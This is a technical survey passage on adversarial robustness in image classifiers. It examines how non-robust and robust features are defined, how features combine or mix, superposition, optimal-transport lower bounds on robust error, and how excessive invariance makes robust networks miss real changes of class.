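In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, curvature fell steeply as the radius first increased, then levelled off because little was left to remove. Gradient similarity fell gradually throughout. They conjecture that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small radii but not at large ones. They attribute the falling similarity to training on perturbed images, which differ from natural ones, but it could also fall because a network drops features that other networks use.

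### Do very robust networks become alike?

*If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) reports that networks with different architectures become more similar as their robustness increases. According to *a better index of similarity*, a post on lead author Haydn Jones's website, a more robust network is also more similar to every other architecture "at any level of robustness". This is hard to reconcile with the decline that Springer and colleagues measured beyond a radius of 1. The 2022 paper also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks is asymmetric, as one would expect if standard networks use most of the features that robust networks use, plus many others.

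Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, 2025) compared networks trained at the same ℓ2 radius, with radii up to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and up to 1 on CIFAR-10. When they rebuilt images from one network and fed them to another, the two networks' last hidden layers became more similar as the radius grew, on all three data sets. This suggests that fewer features are available to networks trained at a larger radius.

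On ordinary photographs, however, the networks' predictions agreed less as the radius grew. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final linear classifier. They took ImageNet networks trained at radius 3, replaced the classifier, and trained only the new one. Agreement rose above that of the original networks, both robust and standard, although accuracy fell. In the terms of the 2019 framework, the networks had learned similar features f but given them different weights w_f.

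### Features that several classes share

A feature's critical radius does not fully determine whether it survives adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that help identify more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they multiplied the last-layer features by the classifier's weights for that class and averaged each product over perturbed test images. If two classes have similar lists of averages, the network is relying on features that both classes share.

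During 200 passes through CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at the 108th pass and then declined. The network's reliance on features shared between classes also rose towards the peak and was much lower by the end. Wei and colleagues explain that wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from a frog but also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by giving wheels less weight, even though this lowers its robust accuracy on new images. Robust accuracy fell further from its peak at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 than at 2/255. Wei and colleagues also prove, in a simplified data model, that training at a larger radius is more likely to eliminate shared features.

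Wheels are large and easy to see, so a small perturbation is unlikely to erase them. The network drops them because of how the training labels treat similar classes. When Wei and colleagues trained a network to match another network's graded predictions as well as the labels, it kept most of the features that similar classes share. The two-class definitions do not capture this effect, because a feature that is equally common in both classes has a usefulness of zero.

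### Dropped features and superposition

In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are not all at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an adversary can make many of these small effects add up.

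Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. The approximation was consistently better for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition, the storing of several features in the same dimensions. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to approximate, with or without superposition.

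In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition because it drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. The experiments used small models that compressed 100 numbers, each counted as a feature, into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. There were no class labels. Adversarial training used a single ℓ2 radius, equal to 10% of the average length of the input.

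In the main test, 30 of the features were multiplied by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity (the share of inputs set to zero), while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels. The result is clear-cut because the radius falls between two widely separated groups of features. It is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the sparsity, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can take and less than a third of the smallest value of an active strong one. Because the test used only one radius at each sparsity level and no features of intermediate strength, it cannot show whether features in real data form groups or a range.

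An earlier test in the same paper used 100 features with identical distributions, so no feature was more robust than another in the data. Adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training did at every level of sparsity. Differences in robustness between features cannot explain those losses, which the paper links to interference in the compressed representation.

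## What happens to usefulness and robustness when features are combined?

The definitions apply to each feature separately, but a classifier uses a weighted sum of features. If robust features all have positive weights, their sum is robust too. Subtracting one robust feature from another can give a non-robust one, so a classifier built only from robust features can be non-robust. Adding two non-robust features can also give a robust one.

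### Adding robust features

Let f₁ and f₂ be robust features with robust usefulness γ₁ and γ₂, and let g = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where both weights are positive. For any permitted perturbation δ,

y·g(x+δ) = w₁ · y·f₁(x+δ) + w₂ · y·f₂(x+δ).

Each term on the right is at least its weight times the lowest value that the adversary could reach by attacking that feature alone. The worst case of the sum is therefore no worse than the sum of the worst cases. Averaging over the data gives

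E[ inf over δ of y·g(x+δ) ] ≥ w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ > 0.

To meet the definition, g must also have variance one, so we divide it by its standard deviation, which does not change the sign. f₁ and f₂ each have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard deviation of g is at most w₁ + w₂. The robust usefulness of the scaled sum is therefore at least the weighted average of γ₁ and γ₂, so the sum is at least as robust as the less robust of its two parts. The same argument works for any number of features.

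The argument fails for a negative weight because the definition of a robust feature limits only how low an adversary can push y·f₂, and the worst case for −f₂ depends on how high the adversary can push y·f₂.

### Subtracting robust features

Suppose the classes are equally common, the input has a strong coordinate x₁ = y and a faint one x₃ = 0.05·y, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Feature | Scaled to variance one | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
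|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 | 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₃ | (x₁ + x₃) / 1.05 | 1 | 0.81 |
| (x₁ + x₃) − x₁ | x₃ / 0.05 | 1 | −1 |

Both x₁ and x₁ + x₃ are robust, but their difference is x₃, which the adversary can move from 0.05 to −0.05. A classifier that subtracts the first from the second uses only robust features, yet it is right on every unperturbed input and wrong on every input under attack.

Whether training produces such weights depends on the loss. The correlation loss, with a penalty on large weights, weights each feature in proportion to its usefulness, so it never gives a useful feature a negative weight. The squared loss can. Suppose that x₁ now matches the label on only 95% of inputs, while x₃ is still exactly 0.05·y. The two features remain robust, with robust usefulness of 0.8 for x₁ and 0.72 for the scaled sum. But only one weighted sum of them fits every label:

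20·(x₁ + x₃) − 20·x₁ = y.

Minimising the squared error gives this solution, which has 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Predicting the label from the sign of either feature alone would give 95% standard and 95% robust accuracy.

### Pooling many weak features

Goh constructed two useful non-robust features from the main directions in which the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10 vary. To make a *pooled* feature, Goh discarded all directions above a chosen level of robustness, gave each remaining direction the sign of its correlation with the label, and added them up:

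Σ sign( E[ y·(a_i·x) ] ) · a_i.

This list of weights, scaled so that the feature has variance one, defines the feature. Goh took the idea from the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which many weak features together predict the label well.

Pooling directions increases usefulness because their correlations with the label add up, while their unrelated variation partly cancels out. Suppose n uncorrelated, orthogonal directions each have usefulness ρ and standard deviation σ. Their sum has standard deviation σ√n, and its average product with the label is nρσ, so its usefulness is ρ√n. The summed weights have ℓ2 length √n, so Goh's formula for linear features gives a slope of √n / (σ√n) = 1/σ, the same as for a single direction.

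For example, if 100 directions each have a usefulness of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the pooled feature has a usefulness of 0.5. An adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 lowers the usefulness of either a single direction or the pool by 2.5, to −2.45 and −2 respectively. Pooling raises the critical radius from 0.005 to 0.05, which is still well below the adversary's radius of 0.25.

Goh thinks the pooled feature is closer than the other to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The directions that make it useful also make it fragile, so an adversary who reverses the feature reverses real information about the label.

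### Mixing a useful feature with a useless one

Goh's other construction is a *mixed* feature, a weighted sum of a robust, useful direction and a fragile, useless one. Let x₁ = y again, and let x₂ be noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, independent of the label. The sum x₁ + 20·x₂ has a variance of 1 + 400 × 0.0001 = 1.04 and a standard deviation of about 1.02, so the feature is

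f(x) = (x₁ + 20·x₂) / 1.02.

The usefulness of f is 1/1.02, or 0.98. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can shift x₁ by 0.1 and 20·x₂ by 2, which lowers the robust usefulness to (1 − 2.1)/1.02, or −1.08. By definition, f is a useful non-robust feature. But x₂ contains no information about the label, and x₁, which contains all of it, has a robust usefulness of 0.9.

Reducing the weight on x₂ from 20 to 9 still leaves enough noise to bring the robust usefulness down to exactly 0, and any weight above 9 makes it negative. At a weight of 9, the noise supplies only 0.8% of the feature's variance, and the feature's correlation with x₁ is 0.996. Two features can therefore be almost identical on the data and still fall into different categories.

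Goh calls this a flaw in the definition of robust usefulness, because "cross contamination" alone can make a feature non-robust. Goh found no concise definition that separates mixed features from pooled ones, and left the problem open.

The mirror image of f, (x₁ − 20·x₂)/1.02, has the same usefulness and robust usefulness as f. When we add the two features, the noise cancels and the sum is proportional to x₁, so its robust usefulness is 0.9. No single perturbation is the worst case for both features, because the adversary lowers f by shifting x₂ against the label, and the same shift raises the mirror image.

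At this radius, the sum stays robust as long as neither weight is more than about 2.6 times the other. The correlation loss gives the two features equal weights because they are equally useful, and the squared loss does so because equal weights fit the labels exactly. In this case, ordinary training on two non-robust features produces a robust classifier.

### What training on D_det rules out

If the non-robust features of real images were all mixtures of this kind, they would do little to explain why networks are vulnerable. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definitions allow mixed features but argue that these cannot explain the results on D_det, the training set in which each image is perturbed towards a wrong label chosen by a fixed rule. The perturbation would reverse only the useless part of a mixed feature. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a new network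 trained on D_det would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the original test images.

In the two-coordinate example, there are two classes, so the new label is t = −y. An attack on f at radius 0.1 moves both coordinates towards t. The strong coordinate x₁ goes from −t to −0.9t, while x₂ becomes 0.1t plus its original noise. A linear classifier trained on these two coordinates with the squared loss puts all its weight on x₁, with a negative sign, because this fits the new labels exactly, and it therefore misclassifies every example in the original data.

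Real networks trained on D_det classified the original test images with accuracy far above chance, so they did not fail in this way. This is strong evidence against the idea that all non-robust features are mixtures whose parts a new network can easily separate.

The example also shows that the definitions alone do not predict the result, because training on D_det fails even though the data contain a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this in a remark, saying that their experiments support a stronger and more detailed claim than the definitions can express, and they leave closing this gap to future work.

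Their reply assumes that the new network can use the robust part of a mixture separately. Suppose instead that it can use only f as a whole. After the attack, f equals (1.1t + 20 × noise)/1.02, so the average of t·f is 1.08 and the network gives f a positive weight. On the original data, f has a usefulness of 0.98, and the network is right on practically every input. So if networks tend to learn certain mixtures as single units, training on D_det can succeed without any feature that is useful and fragile in the way the pooled feature is.

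Goh checked D_det for leakage and found that its robust features point to the wrong labels on balance. This check does not show whether a deep network responds to those features separately or only as part of a mixture. The D_det results held for several architectures, so if mixtures were responsible, they would have to form in much the same way in each.

### Do trained networks learn mixtures?

There is a theoretical reason to expect similar mixtures in different networks. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analyse a two-layer network trained on artificial data. Each input combines about k of d possible patterns, which are at right angles to each other, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of their strengths. They prove that standard training gives almost perfect standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Ignoring constant factors, a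 typical trained unit has the weights

M_j + (k/d) · Σ w_i·M_i,

where M_j is one pattern, the sum runs over all the others, and w_i is the weight of pattern i in the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a *dense mixture*.

The dense mixture matters only under attack. Suppose the constants are 1, d = 10,000 and k = 28, so k/d = 0.0028. An ordinary input contains few patterns, and their contributions partly cancel, so the dense mixture adds only about 0.003 to a unit's value. But an adversary can spread a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2 over all 10,000 patterns, which changes the unit's value by 0.0028 × 0.2 × √10,000 = 0.056. If 28 units are active and all shift in the same direction, the total changes by about 1.6, enough to reverse a typical output of around 1.

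These units resemble Goh's mixed feature, but their fragile part is a dense mixture that correlates with the label, not useless noise. Gradient descent adds the mixture because of this correlation, even though the network barely needs it for accuracy. In the noiseless version of the model, the label is defined as the sign of the full weighted sum of patterns. A network that learned this direction from relabelled adversarial examples would classify the original inputs correctly. The direction depends on the data, not on the network's random starting weights, so separately trained networks acquire the same weakness.

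Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training can remove the dense mixtures while leaving most of each unit's weights unchanged. They found a similar pattern in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training starting from an ordinary network raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, but most units' old and new weights remained closely aligned. On this account, adversarial training removes the mixtures from existing features instead of replacing those features.

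A network can also lose robustness by adding features together too early. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study two classes of data, each made up of several clusters. The k cluster centres are at right angles to each other and lie √d from the origin, where d is the number of input coordinates. The paper proves that gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres, although a much more robust network exists.

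Let d = 10,000 and k = 100, and ignore the noise around the centres. A direction that adds the 50 centres of one class and subtracts the 50 of the other has an ℓ2 length of 1,000. The label times the weighted sum is 10,000 for every input, so the critical radius is 10,000/1,000 = 10. If each cluster instead has its own unit, which switches on only when an input is at least halfway to that cluster's centre, an adversary needs a perturbation of about 50 to switch a unit on or off. Each unit, with its sign reversed for the second class, is a robust feature below that radius, and so is the sum of these signed units.

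This is consistent with the rule that sums of robust features are robust. The linear score for a single cluster has a critical radius of about 1, and pooling raises it to 10. The larger gain comes from applying the thresholds before adding, because they remove small changes that would otherwise accumulate. Li and colleagues prove that a network trained to identify the individual clusters learns them separately and achieves the best possible robustness up to a constant factor.

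Mixtures also arise in superposition, where features overlap because a network stores more of them than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads out for feature j as

a_j + Σ a_i · (v_j·v_i),

where a_j is the feature's own strength, v_j is its direction, and the sum runs over the other features. They conclude that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network encodes it.

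Under the 2019 definitions this is impossible, because a feature is a fixed function of the input. The disagreement is largely about the word "feature", which Stevinson and colleagues use for the underlying concept, whose strength is a_j. The function that the classifier uses is the whole readout, a mixture whose robust usefulness can be much lower than that of a_j.

They tested the idea on a task where each input coordinate is evidence for one class and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the model's. In a model with as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any radius they tried. Attacks succeeded when the model had to compress six classes into two dimensions, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those predicted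 from the overlaps.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classifier of networks trained on CIFAR-10, and used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes it did not target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded at that width, so overlap between the final class directions cannot fully explain them.

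Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain D_det itself, suggesting that training on relabelled examples works because the perturbations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". The reply to Goh does not exclude this version of the mixture hypothesis, but Gorton and Lewis do not test it by training a network on relabelled images. D_det also does not show whether a fragile feature is a small part of a robust one, so it leaves untested the entangled features that *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* describes, such as one that responds to a dog's nose.

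### Useless coordinates, useful combinations

A conference reviewer of the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues raised a different concern about judging features individually. Suppose that the inputs lie on two circles around the origin, with class +1 on a circle of radius 1 and class −1 on a circle of radius 2. Each coordinate has an average of zero on both circles, so its usefulness is zero, and so is that of any weighted sum of the two coordinates. But the distance r from the centre identifies the class perfectly. Scaled to mean zero and variance one, it becomes

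f(x) = (1.5 − r) / 0.5,

which equals the label on every input and has the maximum usefulness of 1. It is also robust at small radii. An ℓ2 adversary can change r by ε, so the robust usefulness is 1 − 2ε and the critical radius is 0.5, half the gap between the circles.

The reviewer also answered that the definition allows any function of the input to be a feature, so the distance is itself a feature and doesn't have to be built from the coordinates. A classifier can also get it by adding features, if it has suitable ones to start from. For example, the negated squares of the two coordinates each have a usefulness of about 0.59, and their sum, scaled to variance one, has a usefulness of 1.

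Multiplying features can produce a useful feature when adding them cannot. Suppose two coordinates are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Any function of one coordinate alone has zero usefulness, and so does any sum of such functions. The product has a usefulness of 1 and, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a robust usefulness of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

When every function is available as a feature, a single feature is always enough to reach the maximum usefulness. The reviewer identified this feature as the probability of the class given the input, up to shifting and scaling. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. The average label for that input is 2p(x) − 1, and replacing y with this value does not change the average of y·f(x). Among features with mean zero and variance one, that average is largest when f is an increasing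 linear function of p.

Counting every function as a feature solves the problem of the circles, but it also allows Goh's mixed feature. Restricting features to linear functions would not help, because it would exclude the distance from the centre and still allow the mixed feature.

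## Which facts about the data do the definitions reveal, and which do they miss?

Practically every data distribution has useful non-robust features, because any function of the input counts as a feature. We therefore learn nothing about the data by proving that one exists. Whether a robust feature exists depends on the data, particularly on how far apart the two classes are. Neither definition accounts for whether a perturbation has changed an input's correct class.

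### Every robust feature has a non-robust twin

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition of a non-robust feature "vacuous". Nakkiran writes that, under this definition, every distribution has non-robust features, and every robust feature f has a non-robust counterpart f′ that agrees with f on the data.

For an ℓ∞ adversary with radius ε, f′ can be constructed from a grid over the space of images, with a spacing of ε/2 in every coordinate. The grid points alternate between plus and minus along the first coordinate, so every image has points of both kinds within ε. The function f′ equals M at the plus points, −M at the minus points and f everywhere else, where M is any positive number.

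If pixel values vary continuously, an image drawn from the data has probability zero of landing exactly on a grid point, so f′ has the same mean, variance and usefulness as f. But the adversary can move every image of class +1 to a minus point and every image of class −1 to a plus point. This makes y·f′ equal to −M on every input, so the robust usefulness of f′ is at most −M. The construction can start from any useful feature, and one exists whenever the inputs contain any information about the label.

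Requiring features to be continuous does not solve the problem. We can replace each isolated value with a narrow bump, where f′ still equals M or −M at the grid point but returns steadily to f within a distance of ε/8. Each bump is half as wide as the grid spacing, so in 3,072 dimensions the bumps fill only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the space, which is less than 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. If we shift the grid randomly, any given image has this same chance of falling inside a bump. Some position of the grid therefore leaves all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images outside every bump, and f′ then agrees with f on the entire data set.

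A limit on a feature's steepness guarantees robustness at small radii. By the Lipschitz bound given earlier, a feature with usefulness ρ and Lipschitz constant L is robust at every radius below ρ/L. At the customary radius of 8/255, a feature with a usefulness of 0.9 is therefore robust if its Lipschitz constant is 28 or less. The bumps are much steeper. If f lies between −1 and 1 and M is 1, a bump may have to change the value by 2 over a distance of 1/255, a slope of 510.

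A claim that a data set contains useful non-robust features is therefore informative only if the class of features is stated. Suppose each input is a single number equal to its label. The only useful linear feature is the input itself, which is robust at any radius below 1. These data therefore have no useful non-robust linear feature at radius 0.1, which is an informative fact about them. If all functions are allowed as features, these data do have useful non-robust features, and so do almost any others.

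Engstrom and colleagues reply to the commentators that they developed the framework to describe and predict their experiments, which concern features that networks actually learn. They add that a network will not necessarily learn a useful non-robust function just because one exists for the data, and that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these functions.

The experiment with D_det, the set of images perturbed towards a fixed wrong label, can distinguish learned features from the artificial twin f′. An attack on f′ would move each image to a grid point whose sign matches the new label. A second network trained on these images could learn which grid points go with which label, but this rule would be useless on unperturbed images, and the robust features would point to the wrong class. The network would therefore fail on the original test images, whereas the network in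 the actual experiment did far better than chance. So the evidence that image data contain meaningful non-robust features comes from the experiments, not from the definition alone.

### When can a robust feature exist?

No function can be a robust feature if the two classes are too close together. If the classes are equally common and every input has its own partner of the other class within 2ε, the midpoint argument given earlier shows that the worst-case values of y·f in each pair add up to zero or less. No feature is then robust at radius ε.

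What if only some of the inputs can be paired? Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, give an exact answer for two equally common classes. Let U be the share of the data left over by the pairing that leaves the fewest inputs without a partner within 2ε. Then, over all functions with values ±1,

highest robust usefulness = U, and lowest robust error = (1 − U)/2.

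Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here a pair of points has cost 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and cost 1 otherwise, and U is the lowest average cost. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of essentially the same result.

In one example, three inputs of class +1 lie on a line at 0, 2 and 10, and three of class −1 lie at 1, 3 and 20. If the adversary's radius is 0.5, inputs up to 1 apart can be partners. Pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 leaves only 10 and 20 unpaired, so U is 1/3 and the best possible robust accuracy is 2/3. A classifier that predicts +1 below 15 and −1 above it achieves this accuracy, because it classifies the inputs at 0, 2, 10 and 20 correctly under every allowed perturbation.

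For a finite data set, the theorem follows from the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result about matching. Two inputs of opposite classes are linked if they are within 2ε of each other. A classifier can withstand every perturbation on a set of inputs if no two of them are linked, because the adversary cannot move inputs of different classes to the same point. The König–Egerváry theorem implies that the largest such set omits exactly one input for each pair in the largest possible pairing of linked inputs. In the example, this set omits two inputs and keeps four.

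The value U applies before the function is scaled to mean zero and variance one. With balanced classes, subtracting the mean does not change this value, and dividing by a standard deviation below 1 raises it if it is positive. After scaling, no feature can have a robust usefulness above √U, because the paired inputs contribute zero or less and a feature with variance one can contribute at most √U on the remaining share U. In the example, this limit is 0.58, and the classifier above has a scaled robust usefulness of 0.45.

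Pydi and Jog also prove that, for bounded data, U is zero only if a complete pairing exists in which no partners are more than 2ε apart. A robust feature therefore exists at exactly those radii where no such pairing exists. The largest critical radius that any feature can have is half the longest distance in the best complete pairing. In the example, that pairing must match 10 with 20, so some feature is robust at every radius below 5. Yet two thirds of the inputs have a partner they can be confused with from radius 0.5 onwards. U is therefore more informative than the existence of a robust feature.

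The theorem also covers classes that overlap. In the earlier example, the classes are two normal distributions with means of plus and minus (0.5, 0.2, 0.05), and the best linear classifier under an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 has weights (0.4, 0.1, 0). If each coordinate has variance 1, this classifier's robust accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 0.41, the ℓ2 length of the weights. This probability is about 66%, compared with an accuracy of 71% for the best classifier without an adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that no classifier, linear or not, can have higher robust accuracy.

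### How far apart are the classes in real image sets?

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible robust error for two classes at a time, using 2,000 training images from each. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, this error was almost always zero for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) at radii below 0.5. At 0.5, the adversary can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy falls to chance. For the two CIFAR-10 classes, errors became unavoidable only above a radius of 0.2. For a different pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Pydi and Jog found that the lowest possible error was still zero at 40/255, five times the usual radius.

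In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table below reproduces their smallest ℓ∞ distances, with half the training distance added for comparison with the radius.

| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of that | Smallest distance, test to training |
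|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of the 73,257 images, including a duplicated picture with two different labels. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. One duplicated picture with two labels reduces the smallest distance to zero, but it forces only one error, which lowers the best possible accuracy on SVHN by about 0.001 percentage points.

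When the classes are at least 2r apart, Yang and colleagues can write down a feature that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. For two classes, it is

f(x) = ( distance to class −1 − distance to class +1 ) / 2r.

An input of class +1 is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1. A perturbation of length r changes each distance by at most r, so it changes f by at most 1. The sign of f therefore stays correct under any perturbation shorter than r. For separated classes, the sign of f has usefulness and robust usefulness both equal to 1.

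They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these image sets. This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the weak coordinates in their toy model are normally distributed, so the classes overlap. But it suggests that the toy model is a poor guide to what is possible on photographs.

The formula for separation uses the distance to every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the data set, a serious limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. That distance was 0.27 in the sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that Risse and colleagues used, and 0.212 in the full training set. Yang and colleagues argue that closer pairs must be rare, since none appear between the test and training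 sets. Even so, a test image can be far from the wrong class without being near the right one, so separation does not guarantee that a nearest-neighbour rule will classify it correctly.

To see how much depends on unseen images, Pydi and Jog replaced each CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed noise centered on it. When the noise was half as large as the average distance between images of the two classes, every classifier had a robust error of at least 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 3. For the original images, the lowest possible error at that radius was zero. Random noise is a crude model of new photographs, but the comparison shows that the lowest possible error may be zero on a sample and higher on the distribution.

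A robust feature can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any number of training examples, there is a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple method learns a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on all of them, but every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over the family. In terms of the definitions, each distribution has a feature with a robust usefulness of 1, but no method learns ±1 functions whose robust usefulness averages above 0.02 over the family.

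This may partly explain why trained networks fall so far short of the bounds. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison has about 75% robust accuracy at a radius where the measured separation would allow 100%. Yang and colleagues found that robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap for two of them.

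Later work extended the bounds. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit limits from the high-dimensional geometry of each class. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) covers more than two classes, where knowing which pairs of inputs the adversary can make identical is no longer enough. Suppose three equally common inputs belong to three different classes. If the adversary can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses at random between the two remaining candidates is right half the time. If the adversary can make all three identical, the best possible accuracy is one third. Dai and colleagues therefore record every group of inputs that can be made identical and find the best classifier by linear programming. They found that adversarially trained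 networks fell much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two.

### When a small change alters the correct class

The definitions compare f(x+δ) with y, the label of the original input. If the perturbation turns an image of a 3 into an image of a 5, a feature still has to indicate "3" to count as robust. At a large enough radius, a robustly useful feature may therefore fail to reflect a real change in the input.

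In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that networks can be too insensitive to changes in their input, as well as too sensitive. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that networks trained to withstand norm-bounded perturbations were less sensitive to real changes of class than ordinary networks.

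Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this with human labellers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program looked for a similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

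| Limit on the change | Successful, by program | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55% of the images, typically after changing about 25 of the 784 pixels. People almost never disagreed about the unaltered digits.

Networks trained for robustness often kept the old label. On the program's successful images at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never agreed with them. These percentages come from only about 21 images, but the pattern was the same at radius 0.4 and with other robust models.

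The clearest case is a network whose designers proved that it keeps 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a radius of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's label only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it matched their label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people see a different digit.

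The distance between classes in the data does not reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues found that no two MNIST training images of different digits are close enough to conflict at radius 0.3, so a function can keep the original label throughout the ball around every training image and make no training errors. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the altered digits may never occur in MNIST, even with unlimited data, because its images are centred and cleaned up.

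An *overly robust* feature predicts the label in a particular data set and withstands perturbations that change the correct class. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify the digit 8 in MNIST, although it would presumably be of little use for handwritten digits in general. Since most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, changing them by 0.4 seldom moves them across 0.5.

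In a simplified version of their mathematical model, the definitions can reverse the roles of two features. The first coordinate, x₁, is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct class. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time in the cleaned-up data set, but barely more than half the time in general. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6, the adversary can change the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂.

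| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x₁, which determines the class | 1 | −0.2 |
| Sign of x₂, which usually matches it in this data set | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the definitions, the feature that determines the class is non-robust and the accidental one is robust. Adversarial training at this radius would favour the accidental feature.

### Can a better choice of perturbations solve this?

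A smaller radius can help, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that no single radius works if the norm does not match human judgement. A small patch that covers the object in a photograph can have the same ℓ2 length as faint noise spread over the whole picture, so a radius large enough to include the noise also includes the patch. They prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images, because a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would solve the task.

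Even networks adversarially trained on MNIST at radii below 0.1 were more likely than an ordinary network to miss the class changes made at radius 0.3 or more. The definitions do not predict this, because robustness at radius 0.1 does not constrain a feature's values at larger distances. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but the ones trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

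In the original definition, Ilyas and colleagues allow the perturbation set Δ(x) to differ between inputs, so one could also answer the objection by excluding every perturbation that changes the correct class. The objection then applies to the habit of using the same ball around every input, not to the definition itself. Engstrom and colleagues agree that norm-bounded changes are only a very small part of what models should withstand.

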